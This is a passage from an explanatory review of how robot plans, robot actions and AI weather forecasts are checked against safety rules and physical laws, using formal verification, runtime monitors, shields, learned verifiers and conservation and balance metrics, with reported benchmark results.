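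Even with both assumptions, the theorem as stated doesn't hold for every safety rule. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the kitchen after it has been in the isolation ward. One program collects laundry from the ward and ends in the corridor. Another starts in the corridor and fetches meals from the kitchen. Each program satisfies the rule by itself, and going from corridor to corridor is harmless, so both assumptions are met. But running the first program and then the second takes the robot from the ward to the kitchen, which breaks the rule. The published proof concludes that the whole run is safe because the history is safe up to the join and the second program is safe alone, but this doesn't follow when the rule depends on where the robot has already been.

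The result does hold for rules whose violations can always be detected from one moment or two consecutive moments, because those moments fall either within one program or where one program ends and the next begins. All the rules in the study are of this kind. For a rule that depends on earlier events, engineers can add a proposition such as "has_been_in_ward" and check the second program with it set to true at the start. This catches the kitchen error without checking every sequence of programs.

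### Replaying a fixed plan

Plan validation suits a list of actions without branches. Engineers describe the task in the planning language PDDL, where a state is a set of facts and each action has preconditions and effects. For example, a robot must be facing a box to pick it up, and afterwards the robot is holding it. The validator starts from the initial state and checks the first action's preconditions. If they hold, it applies the action's effects to get the next state, then repeats the process for each remaining action. Finally, it tests the trajectory constraints on the whole sequence of states and the goal on the last state.

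*SafeInferCom* (2026) checks robot plans while a model is still generating them and classifies the results as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. In its standard benchmarks, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions did not hold. *SLoSa* separates precondition failures from safety violations, so that its training reward can treat them differently.

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LexiCon*, a benchmark for planning under constraints, give a case in which a plan reaches its goal and is still invalid. A simulated robot in a building with four rooms has to reach a red ball, under three constraints:

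- The green door stays locked.
- The robot is in room 1 at some point.
- Whenever the robot has been in room 1, the purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later.

The model DeepSeek R1 wrote a plan of seven actions. Replaying it gives these states:

| After action | Robot | Purple box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | room 1 | room 1 |
| 1. Go to the purple door | room 1 | room 1 |
| 2. Open it | room 1 | room 1 |
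| 3. Go through | room 2 | room 1 |
| 4. Go to the blue door | room 2 | room 1 |
| 5. Open it | room 2 | room 1 |
| 6. Go through | room 4 | room 1 |
| 7. Go to the red ball | room 4, at the ball | room 1 |

The plan ends with the goal met, the green door stays locked throughout, and the robot starts in room 1. The third constraint fails because the box never leaves room 1. Checking only the goal would have missed this failure. Without constraints, the robot can reach a ball in four actions, but the shortest plan that satisfies all three needs 14 actions.

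Two other models failed earlier in the replay. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put it down while facing a door. Adding constraints made the tasks much harder for these 2025 models. In a block-stacking task, o3 found a shortest valid plan in 76% of runs with one constraint, 26% with five and none with ten.

Mantenoglou and colleagues need a planner to find the length of the shortest valid plan, but they report that none supports such constraints together with actions whose effects depend on the state. They therefore use a compiler to rewrite the constraints as preconditions, effects and goals, and they also run the validator on the rewritten task. For the box, such a rewrite could add a fact "box_due" that becomes true when the robot is in room 1 and false when the box is in room 3. The goal would then also require "box_due" to be false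 at the end.

Validation is fast because it follows only one sequence of states. A 14-action plan has 15 states to check, however many others are possible. But this works only if each action has one known result and nothing except the plan's actions changes the state, two assumptions that *SafeInferCom* makes explicit. A validator that replayed the right turn on a clear road would pass it, because no action in the plan makes a car appear.

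The action descriptions must also be correct, and language models have been poor at writing them. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL had the correct meaning. An engineer who knows the robot should therefore write or review the descriptions, which can then be reused for many plans.

### When a pass does not carry over

In the driving study, Yang and colleagues prove that a plan that passes the model checker also meets the checked requirements in the real system if the system model contains every change the real system can make. Few models of a public road meet this condition.

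In the intersection model, a car comes from the left only when the light is not green. A controller that turns right whenever the light is green and there is no pedestrian at the right, without looking for cars, therefore satisfies the right-turn rule. The proof is valid for this model, but the model leaves out drivers who run red lights, and on a real road one of them could hit the vehicle.

Engineers can look for such omissions by running the controller in a simulator or on the road and recording how the scene changes. If a recorded change is missing from the system model, they add it and repeat the check. Yang and colleagues, who ran their controllers in the driving simulator Carla, suggest that such runs can show whether a model is complete. But a few hundred runs can easily miss a rare event, so finding no omissions is weak evidence that the model is complete.

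Sometimes the missing event first appears when the controller is already in use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Repair High-Level Robot Controllers from Assumption Violations* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from controllers whose environment has broken an assumption. A language model proposes a repair, and a formal check tests it. If the check finds unsafe behaviour or an unfinished task, the model tries again. The paper demonstrates this on 12 violations.

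#### Misaligned text

A proof about the automaton does not apply to the plan if the two differ. The rephrased "if it is safe" made a plan look worse than it was, and the same kind of mistake can make a bad plan pass. GLM2FSA uses a language model to decide whether two phrases have the same effect and merges them if the answer is yes. If it merged "look for cars" with "wait for cars to pass", the checker would analyse a more careful plan than the one in the text. The LexiCon verifier replaces an action it doesn't recognise with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. The verdict then applies to the corrected plan, so the robot has to carry out that version.

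Ramani and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the whole conversion by having it turn plans from the benchmark PlanBench into NuSMV models and formulas. For 6.9% of the plans, its output produced no verdict. For the rest, NuSMV judged correctly whether the plan was valid 95.9% of the time. When asked directly, GPT-5 was correct 99.6% of the time and took a third as long. So on these plans, the formal check introduced more errors through translation than it removed from GPT-5's reasoning. The formal check's advantage is that a person can inspect the model and the formula, which matters because some of the NuSMV models GPT-5 wrote passed without fully reflecting the plan.

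The choice of formula can also cause problems. Ramani and colleagues express success as "eventually goal". A plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it satisfies this formula, but a validator would reject that plan because validators check whether the goal holds in the last state.

#### Actions that fail and sensors that miss

Both methods assume that each action has its intended effect. After "pick", a replay treats the robot as holding the box even if the real gripper missed it, and every later state is then wrong. If each action has its intended effect 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 14 actions of the box plan succeed in about 87% of runs.

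The propositions also have to be true. A controller that tests for a car from the left depends on a detector that sees the car. Yang and colleagues compared an object detector on simulated and real driving images and found similar accuracy at each confidence level. They conclude that their controllers keep the same formal guarantee on the road. That conclusion is too strong, because a detector with similar accuracy in both settings can also make similar errors in both. If it misses one car in 20, the vehicle will turn in front of some of the missed cars, even though its plan satisfied every rule.

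Engineers can include such failures in the system model by giving an action two possible results. After "pick", the robot may or may not hold the box, and a plan passes only if it checks the gripper and tries again when the gripper is empty. Engineers also have to limit how often failures can occur in the model. If the gripper can miss every time, no plan is certain to deliver the box, and if the brakes can fail at any moment, no plan that involves driving towards people is safe. Engineers often assume at most one or two failures per run. The proof then covers only runs within that limit, and they have to estimate from tests how often a real robot exceeds it.

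## Checking robot actions as they happen

A vision-language-action model generates a fraction of a second of movement at a time. The robot carries out the movement, and the model uses new camera images to generate the next one. Roboticists call such a controller a policy, and one complete run of it on a task a rollout. Because the model produces no plan that engineers could check in advance, checks must happen during the rollout. A runtime monitor records violations, a shield replaces unsafe actions, and a learned verifier picks the most promising of several candidate actions.

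### From a rule to a monitor

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, use runtime monitors to test household robots in simulation. In one group of tasks, a robot arm has to close the lid of a hinged jar and carry the jar to a marked spot. The rule has two parts:

- The jar stays on the table until its lid is closed.
- The jar always stays upright and never falls to the floor.

The first part uses "weak until", which, unlike ordinary "until", doesn't require the lid ever to close. A robot that leaves the jar alone therefore obeys the rule. Under ordinary "until" it would break the rule, but not at any particular step, because the lid could still close later. With the weak form, every violation happens at a definite step.

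The simulator supplies the exact state of every object, and a few lines of code turn it into propositions. The jar counts as upright, for example, while it tilts by less than 30 degrees. Before the rollout starts, a program converts each part of the rule into an automaton. The one for the first part has three states:

- **Waiting:** the lid has not closed yet. If it closes, the monitor moves to "done". If the jar leaves the table first, the monitor moves to "violated".
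- **Done:** nothing that happens later can break this part of the rule.
- **Violated:** no arrow leads out of this state, so it is called absorbing.

The second part needs only "fine" and "violated". Here is an invented rollout in which the gripper catches the rim of the jar:

| Step | Event | On table | Closed | Tilt | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper reaches the lid | yes | no | 0° | waiting | fine |
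| 2 | Gripper catches the rim | yes | no | 6° | waiting | fine |
| 3 | Jar rises with the lid open | no | no | 14° | violated | fine |
| 4 | Jar comes back down | yes | no | 2° | violated | fine |
| 5 | Lid closes | yes | yes | 0° | violated | fine |
| 6 | Robot carries the jar to the spot | no | yes | 5° | violated | fine |

The monitor fails the rollout even though it ends with a closed, upright jar in the right place, which would pass a check of the last state alone. The monitor also reports which part of the rule the rollout violated and when. It doesn't stop the robot, so Peng and colleagues can record success and safety separately.

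The automaton also shows a gap in the rule. Because "done" is permanent, the monitor reports nothing if the lid swings open again while the robot carries the jar, unless the jar tips or falls. The rule "always (on table or closed)" would catch this.

### Safety through inaction

ManiGuard has 200 base tasks in six families. Each task also has four variants, each changing one thing: the colour of the main object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room. That makes 1,000 scenarios, and Peng and colleagues ran each policy three times on every scenario. With some additional experiments, the total is over 23,000 rollouts.

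Three of the policies, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, had no training on these tasks. On the original tasks, they succeeded in less than 2% of rollouts but obeyed the rules in 78% to 83%. Much of this apparent safety came from doing nothing useful, since the arm never touched a task-relevant object in between half and four-fifths of the "safe" rollouts.

Peng and colleagues therefore count a rollout as engaged from the moment any part of the arm touches such an object. The same three policies broke the rules in 30% to 54% of engaged rollouts. The overall violation rate is the share of rollouts that are engaged multiplied by the violation rate among them, so a policy can lower its overall rate just by acting less. For π0.5, the overall rate is 41.3% × 54.0%, or 22.3%.

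Counting only engaged rollouts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a robot can brush against a cup and then stop. Peng and colleagues' main measure is therefore the safe success rate, which counts only rollouts that are both successful and safe.

### What retraining changed

The same monitors can select training data. Peng and colleagues generated demonstrations with a motion planner, a conventional program that computes collision-free paths. They discarded every demonstration that failed the task or broke a rule and kept 8,000, or 40 per base task. They then fine-tuned four models to imitate these demonstrations, with a separate copy of each model for each family. The fourth model, GR00T N1.6, has no results from before fine-tuning because the original version can't control this arm.

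| Model | Engaged | Violations among engaged | Violations overall | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.3% → 83.7% | 54.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% → 17.5% | 0.3% → 29.8% |
| π0 | 56.3% → 95.8% | 29.6% → 24.8% | 16.7% → 23.8% | 0.2% → 27.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 87.0% after | 32.2% after | 28.0% after | 15.5% after |
| SmolVLA | 33.0% → 88.7% | 51.2% → 42.1% | 16.8% → 37.3% | 0.0% → 7.5% |

Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations made every model safer once it touched something. But π0 and SmolVLA now act so much more often that their overall violation rates went up. In one sense this makes them more dangerous, since they would spill more jars in a kitchen, but the overall rate alone doesn't show that they also became safer once they touched something.

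Between 6% and 21% of the rollouts in which a fine-tuned model completed its task also broke a rule. These rates are misleadingly low because of one family, "clutter", in which the robot takes an object out of crowded tableware. Clutter supplied most of the successes, and no policy broke a clutter rule in simulation. In the other five families, the share of successes that broke a rule was 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T and 12 out of 13 for SmolVLA.

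The results for π0.5 after fine-tuning show how much the families differ:

| Family | What the robot must not do | Safe success | Violations among engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Topple, drop or spill anything | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Jar | Lift the jar before closing it, tip it or drop it | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Stack | Topple or drop anything while unstacking | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Lid | Lift a container before putting its lid on, or drop it | 10.0% | 3.3% |
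| Cabinet | Topple or drop anything while filling a drawer | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Dusty | Touch or drop the food | 0.0% | 45.2% |

More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the gap. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on two task families with 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task. On clutter, safe success rose from 64% to 80%. On cabinet, the violation rate among engaged rollouts was 35%, 32%, 42% and 30%, respectively, and safe success never exceeded 4%. The evidence is limited to two families and a fivefold range of dataset sizes, so a much larger dataset might still help. Peng and colleagues suspect the problem is that the demonstrations show only safe successes and include few recoveries from near misses.

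The timing of violations could guide the choice of better data. SmolVLA's violations usually came almost as soon as the robot touched something, even after fine-tuning. On stack tasks, half of π0.5's violations came more than a third of the way from first contact to the end of the rollout. SmolVLA therefore seems to need better examples of approaching and grasping, while π0.5 seems to need better examples of the movements that follow. A verdict only at the end of each rollout would not distinguish these cases.

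Peng and colleagues fine-tuned and tested extra copies of three models with the safety rule written into the instruction in plain English, with mixed results. On jar tasks, the share of engaged rollouts without a violation rose by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three models. On stack tasks, it fell by 7 or 8 points for two of them. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. SmolVLA's safe success on clutter tasks fell from 26.7% to 1.2% when "pick up" became "lift" and "into" became "in".

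### Monitors on a physical robot

Peng and colleagues repeated part of the test on a real Franka arm, using three fine-tuned policies, one clutter scene and the first half of one cabinet task. They tested 12 combinations of policy and setting, including versions with recoloured or moved objects, and ran each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm. The monitors need the simulator's exact state, so a human operator judged safety on the real arm.

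Simulation predicted task success well, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 12 combinations, but the correlation for the violation rate was only 0.09. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the simulated and real counts could still differ widely. In the clutter scene with recoloured or moved objects, the three policies broke rules in none of 90 simulated rollouts and in 53 of 90 real ones. The simulated physics may make violations too rare, or the operator may have been stricter than the monitor. The study can't separate these explanations because the simulated and real rollouts had different judges.

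A monitor on a real robot would have to rely on cameras or other sensors, and a single wrong reading can have a permanent effect. If the hinge looks closed for one frame, the monitor for the first part of the jar rule moves to "done" and misses everything after that. Engineers can require the same reading over several frames, but the monitor then reacts later.

### A shield with a verified core

This kind of monitor reports a violation only after it has happened, when the jar is already in the air. A shield has to act before the violation, but checking every action takes time. FEARL, Corsi and colleagues' system in which a small network chooses the final action, uses verification to find where the shield is unnecessary.

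The large model, called the controller, sends the small safety network a message of 12 to 128 numbers. The network picks one of three or four actions based on this message and a few safety readings. An indoor robot on wheels, for example, can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its safety readings are 11 distances measured by laser across the half-circle in front of it.

Each rule bans certain actions for a range of readings. One bans going forward when the three middle rays all measure 0.2 metres or less. The rule has to hold for every message the controller could send, so the verifier lets each number in the message take any value between −1 and 1. These fixed limits are essential because the verifier can't cover an unlimited range.

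The verifier divides the space of readings and messages into boxes and certifies those in which the network, tested at sample points, seems never to choose a banned action. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. The calculation took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and engineers run it once, before the robot is in use. During operation, if the current readings and messages fall inside a certified box, the network's action goes straight to the motors. Otherwise, the shield checks the action against the rules and replaces it if necessary.

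Corsi and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional game, in indoor navigation with two different controllers, and in outdoor navigation with a four-legged robot:

| Setting | Certified volume | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
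| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as small, which is true in three of the four rows. The exception is SmolVLA, where the shield replaced about one action in 90 and success fell by 12 percentage points. Only 2.7% of the unshielded rollouts had ended in a violation, so most of the loss must come from the shield substituting safe but unhelpful actions in rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded.

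#### The three bounds

Corsi and colleagues also prove three bounds on the shielded robot's behavior. The bounds depend on how the robot's inputs are spread over the input space. Let D be the highest density of these inputs relative to an even spread. D is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly and at least 100 if they all fall within 1% of the space.

- **Violations:** the share of steps that break a rule is at most 0.005 × D × the certified volume. The 0.005 is the verifier's 0.5% error allowance, so this bound holds with the same 99.99% confidence.
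- **Shield use:** the share of steps that fall outside the certified boxes is at most D × the uncertified volume.
- **Lost performance:** over T steps, the shield reduces the total reward by at most T × D × the uncertified volume × the maximum reward for a whole run.

For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the bounds would be 0.4% for violations and 21% for shield use if inputs were spread perfectly evenly. Real inputs are far from even, since most combinations of 11 distances and 12 message numbers never occur. If the inputs fill 1% of the space, the first bound rises to at least 39% and the second becomes useless because it exceeds 100%. The third bound, on lost reward, is useless even for evenly spread inputs, because over 500 steps it allows a loss of about 105 times the maximum reward.

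The bounds give engineers a reason to enlarge the certified volume during training, but the evidence that the robots are safe comes from the test runs. On a physical indoor robot, Corsi and colleagues ran 18 episodes with the shield and had no collisions, versus a 27.8% collision rate without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be about 15%.

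#### Hazards the safety readings miss

The outdoor robot's safety readings are its position and heading, and its rules only keep it away from the edges of the test area. A person standing in the middle of the area doesn't appear in the readings, so the safety network could walk the robot into that person without breaking a rule, and the table above would still show zero violations.

The indoor robot's laser detects obstacles at only one height, so it can miss a tabletop above the beam or a staircase going down. The rules can also miss thin obstacles, because each rule requires two or three neighbouring rays to be short at the same time. At 0.2 metres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so a thin chair leg blocks at most one of them and no rule applies. In a narrow gap, however, obstacles are close on both sides and the rules together ban turning left, turning right and going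 forward, which leaves the shield with no permitted action.

On the physical robot, the software treats a ray with no valid reading as 3 metres of free space. This is reasonable in a large room, where the laser may have nothing to reflect from. But glass can also fail to return a reading, and the software would then treat a closed glass door as open. The software also averages each ray over three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, a five-scan average overstates the distance by nearly 0.3 metres, more than the 0.2-metre threshold.

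The readings also don't show hazards that depend on what an object is, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a glass too near the edge of a table. Checking the jar rule also requires a record of whether the lid has closed. The safety network uses only the current readings and message, so engineers would have to add the monitor's state as another input.

### Correcting a movement instead of replacing it

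For robot arms, a shield can adjust the movement slightly instead of switching to a different action. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) encloses the gripper and every object in the scene in ellipsoids. At each step, the shield computes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps the gripper's ellipsoid apart from the obstacles' ellipsoids. If no such change exists, the robot stops.

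The filter must distinguish the object the robot is supposed to touch from obstacles, or it would push the gripper away from its target. Earlier systems identify the target with a large vision-language model, which is so slow that they run it only once, at the start. Park and colleagues found that part of the policy's network responds most strongly to the object the robot is approaching, and reading this signal takes less than a millisecond. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 steps per second.

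With moving obstacles, the filter reduced the share of rollouts with a collision from 76% to 27%, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacles only once, at the start, reduced it to 71%. Collisions can still happen even though the mathematics behind such filters is often presented as a guarantee. The calculation covers only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can hit something. It also assumes that the ellipsoids are in the right place, but the tracker keeps an object's last known position whenever the arm hides it from the camera.

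### Choosing among several actions

Most current policies involve some randomness, so running one twice on the same image gives two different movements. A learned verifier scores several candidate movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged and needs no written rules.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a verifier that scores how well a movement matches the instruction. Before the task begins, a vision-language model writes eight versions of the instruction. At each decision, the policy proposes five movements for each version, which makes 40 candidates. The verifier picks the version whose movements score best on average, then the highest-scoring movement for that version. It learned from successful demonstrations to match each scene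 and instruction with the movement from the same demonstration rather than with movements from others.

On familiar simulated tasks with deliberately difficult instructions, π0 succeeded in 41.5% of attempts. Fine-tuning it on reworded instructions raised this to 44%, and adding the verifier raised it to 65.5%. On two tasks with a real arm, the verifier raised the success rate by an average of 45 percentage points.

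Scoring takes only about 8 milliseconds, but generating the candidates is slow. With π0.5, generating and scoring one candidate takes 63 milliseconds, 16 take 453 and 32 take 873. The reported gains used 40 candidates, so a robot with this hardware would make about one decision per second, which may be fast enough to put a can on a plate but not to catch a falling one.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues use only two candidate movements. They let the policy attempt each task many times and label every movement with the final outcome of its attempt. They then train a small network to predict whether the attempt will succeed, given the camera images, the recent history and a proposed movement.

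In simulation, the success rate was 82.3% with the verifier and 78.8% without it, over 600 episodes each, a difference that could be due to chance. The results on a real arm are stronger, with 101 successes in 150 attempts compared with 67 without the verifier. Most of the improvement came from placing a soft toy on a plate and putting a strawberry in a closet, while the gain on a drawer task was not statistically significant. The median time per decision increased from 681 to 718 milliseconds, including the time to run the simulator. Hsieh and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra as the verifier, but it took 7.4 seconds per decision and did not produce a higher success rate than the small network.

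#### Why a high score proves nothing

These verifiers predict whether a movement suits the task without checking it against a safety rule. Hsieh and colleagues' network learns from final outcomes, so if the robot lifts an open jar, spills some of the contents and still delivers it, every movement in that attempt counts as a good example. The ManiGuard results suggest that such cases are common. A verifier trained this way could make a robot more successful but less safe.

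The scores also only rank candidates relative to each other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, train a verifier that takes into account whether a movement continues the previous ones smoothly, and point out that choosing a candidate requires only a ranking, not a calibrated score. The highest-ranked candidate can therefore be dangerous if the others are worse. All three systems act even when every candidate is bad.

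Hsieh and colleagues' verifier has fewer than a million parameters, so it might be small enough to analyse formally, but it is hard to specify what to prove. Its inputs are image features from the large model, and no formula defines which features belong to a scene where the movement will succeed. In FEARL, by contrast, a formal verifier can check the rule "never go forward when these three distances are below 0.2 metres" because it is a property of the small network's inputs and outputs.

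A rule-based filter can first remove candidates that would bring the gripper too close to an obstacle, and a learned verifier can then rank the rest. If no candidate remains, the robot needs a fallback, such as holding its position. For the jar rule, the filter would also have to predict whether a movement will lift the jar before the lid closes. That requires a model of how the gripper, lid and jar interact, and errors in that model can let an unsafe movement through.

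## Checking forecasts and simulations against physical laws

Forecasters have to wait ten days to score a ten-day weather forecast for accuracy, but they can check it against some physical laws immediately. For example, the atmosphere can't lose air, so a forecast in which the total mass of air falls must contain an error.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis, which estimates the past state of the whole atmosphere by combining a conventional forecasting program's calculations with observations. The AI model takes the current state and predicts the state some hours later, often 6 or 24. It then uses that prediction as the next input, so physical errors can build up over the 40 six-hour steps of a ten-day forecast.

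### Why accurate forecasts can be unphysical

The usual accuracy score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across all grid points. This score favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability and raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 in both towns, and the squared errors add up to 800, so the expected total is 400. A forecast of 10 extra metres per second in both towns always has a total of 200, so it scores better even though it matches neither possible outcome.

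*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, June 2026) presents nine physical measures to capture what RMSE misses. They cover conserved totals, the distribution of energy across spatial scales, and balances between variables such as wind and pressure. Kasteleyn and colleagues applied them to ten-day forecasts that five models made from every day of 2020. Three of the models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, learn only from data. NeuralGCM combines neural networks with a conventional fluid solver, and HRES is the conventional high-resolution model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The four models with neural networks date from 2022 to 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

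### Conserved totals

Dry air is the simplest total to check, because nothing adds or removes a significant amount of it in ten days. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre, so dividing it by gravity gives the mass of that air. Subtracting the water vapour leaves the dry air:

M(t) = Σ A × (p / g − W)

drift = 100 × m / M(t₀)

- A is the area of a grid cell, and Σ adds up all the cells on the globe.
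- p is the surface pressure in that cell at time t, in pascals.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
- W is the mass of water vapour above each square metre.
- M(t) is the total mass of dry air at time t, and t₀ is the start of the forecast.
- m is the slope of the straight line that best fits M(t), in kilograms per day.

The result is a percentage per day and should be close to zero. These are the average drifts over the full ten days, in per cent per day:

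| Total | HRES | NeuralGCM | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | −0.0031 | +0.0023 |
| Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | −0.101 | +0.018 | +0.185 | −0.270 |
| Energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.0101 | +0.0029 | −0.0023 | −0.0175 |

FuXi is missing because the archive of forecasts doesn't include its humidity.

The average surface pressure on Earth is about 985 hectopascals (hPa), nearly all of it from dry air. GraphCast's loss of 0.0031% a day is therefore about 0.03 hPa a day, or 160 billion tonnes of air, and reaches 0.3 hPa by day ten. A forecaster wouldn't notice this, since passing weather systems change the pressure by tens of hectopascals. It would matter in a climate simulation, because at the same rate the atmosphere would lose 11 hPa in a year, more than 1% of its mass.

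The drift is meaningful only over long periods. Over the first 12 hours, GraphCast appears to gain air at 0.0091% a day. This may be an artefact, because GraphCast predicts pressure at sea level, and the surface pressure estimate based on it varies with the time of day. When Kasteleyn and colleagues applied the same estimate to HRES, its 12-hour drift rose from 0.0004% to 0.0144% a day, while its ten-day drift stayed at 0.0003%.

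NeuralGCM's excellent score for dry air is weak evidence that it conserves dry air mass. The archive contains no pressure from NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's surface pressure instead. Water vapour makes up only about 0.25% of the atmosphere's mass, so the result would have been close to zero however NeuralGCM's own pressure changed.

Water vapour and energy have no fixed correct total, since evaporation, rain, sunlight and heat loss change them. ERA5 also doesn't close its own water and energy budgets, because some water and energy appear or disappear without a physical cause each time new observations correct its state. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore subtract ERA5's drift from the forecast's drift. A difference of zero means that the forecast matches ERA5's drift, including the artificial part.

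If the tolerance is set to the drift of HRES, the conventional model, Pangu-Weather fails on all three totals (dry air, water and energy). GraphCast passes on energy but fails on dry air, where its drift is ten times that of HRES, and on water, where its drift is nearly twice that of HRES.

GraphCast passes that check with errors that partly cancel. The air above each square metre holds roughly 25 kilograms of water vapour and 2,600 megajoules of energy. GraphCast's extra water adds about 0.12 megajoules of latent heat per square metre each day, but total energy falls by 0.06 megajoules. The other forms of energy must therefore fall by about 0.18 megajoules a day, three times the change in the total.

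### Energy across spatial scales

To measure how much detail a forecast contains, a program splits the wind field into waves of different lengths. Long waves represent the jet stream and large pressure systems, and short waves represent fronts and small storms. The program then divides the forecast's kinetic energy at each wavelength by the kinetic energy in ERA5 at the same wavelength. Kasteleyn and colleagues define the effective resolution as the wavelength at which this ratio falls below one half and stays there for five neighbouring wave numbers. They use the wind at 500 hPa, about 5.5 kilometres up.

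| Effective resolution | HRES | NeuralGCM | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 hours | 112 km | 315 km | 320 km | 269 km | 334 km |
| After 5 days | 112 km | 315 km | 870 km | 486 km | 726 km |
| After 10 days | 112 km | 315 km | 1,127 km | 505 km | 3,128 km |

HRES and NeuralGCM keep all the detail that this measure can detect on their grids, although NeuralGCM's grid is coarser. GraphCast loses much of its detail, and by day ten its forecasts have less than half of ERA5's energy at wavelengths just below 1,100 kilometres.

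The exact numbers depend on the threshold. In a sensitivity test, GraphCast's effective resolution on day ten was 702 kilometres with a threshold of 0.3 and 2,107 kilometres with a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, NeuralGCM did worse than Pangu-Weather.

Forecasts can also have too much fine detail. FuXi has more energy than ERA5 at the finest scales, which Kasteleyn and colleagues suspect is noise between neighbouring grid points. Under some definitions of effective resolution, such noise improves a model's score. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the shortest wave that still has half of ERA5's energy. FengWu got a perfect score on this measure on day 15 because it had too much energy everywhere. A second measure, which penalises excess and missing energy equally, gave it 0.078 out of 1.

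The measured error also depends on the reference. HRES contains more fine detail than ERA5, so it scores worse when ERA5 is the reference. Its error across all wavelengths on day ten was 0.67 against ERA5 and 0.15 against the analysis that ECMWF uses to start HRES forecasts. The data-driven models had larger errors against that analysis than against ERA5, because they had learned ERA5's smoother winds.

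### Balances between variables

A forecast can have the right totals and the right amount of detail while its wind doesn't fit its pressure. Away from the equator, the push from high to low pressure nearly cancels the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. It means that the pressure field implies a wind:

u_g = −1 / (f × R) × ∂Φ/∂φ

v_g = 1 / (f × R × cos φ) × ∂Φ/∂λ

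- u_g and v_g are the eastward and northward winds that balance would require.
- Φ is the geopotential, which is the height of a pressure level multiplied by gravity.
- φ is latitude and λ is longitude, both in radians. ∂Φ/∂φ is the rate at which Φ changes with latitude, and ∂Φ/∂λ the rate at which it changes with longitude.
- R is the radius of the Earth.
- f is the strength of the rotation effect. It equals 2Ω sin φ, where Ω is the speed of the Earth's rotation in radians per second.

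At 45 degrees north, for example, a pressure level that slopes down by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres implies a wind of about 9.5 metres per second.

The imbalance G is the typical difference between the forecast wind, with components u and v, and the implied wind:

G = √( Σ A × [(u − u_g)² + (v − v_g)²] / Σ A )

excess geostrophic imbalance = G(forecast) − G(ERA5)

As before, A is the area of a grid cell. The sums leave out the poles and everything within 10 degrees of the equator, where f is too small for the formula to work.

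Hydrostatic balance concerns the vertical direction. Warm air takes up more space than cold air, so the temperature between two pressure levels determines the distance between them. The check compares the two:

ε = | (Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R_d × T_v × ln(850 / 500) |

H = √( Σ A × ε² / Σ A )

excess hydrostatic imbalance = H(forecast) − H(ERA5)

- Φ₅₀₀ and Φ₈₅₀ are the geopotentials at 500 and 850 hPa.
- R_d is the gas constant of dry air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin.
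- T_v is the average virtual temperature of the layer in kelvin, a temperature adjusted for humidity because moist air is lighter than dry air.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε is the residual in one grid cell, and H is its typical size over the globe.

With a virtual temperature of 270 kelvin, the layer should be about 4,190 metres thick, and each extra degree adds about 15.5 metres.

| Excess imbalance | HRES | NeuralGCM | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
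|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostrophic, 12 hours (m/s) | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 4.90 |
| Geostrophic, 10 days (m/s) | 0.17 | −0.50 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 28.79 |
| Hydrostatic, 12 hours (m²/s²) | −0.74 | −3.63 | −3.98 | −4.33 | −10.08 |
| Hydrostatic, 10 days (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −11.92 | −19.45 | −12.26 | −33.63 |

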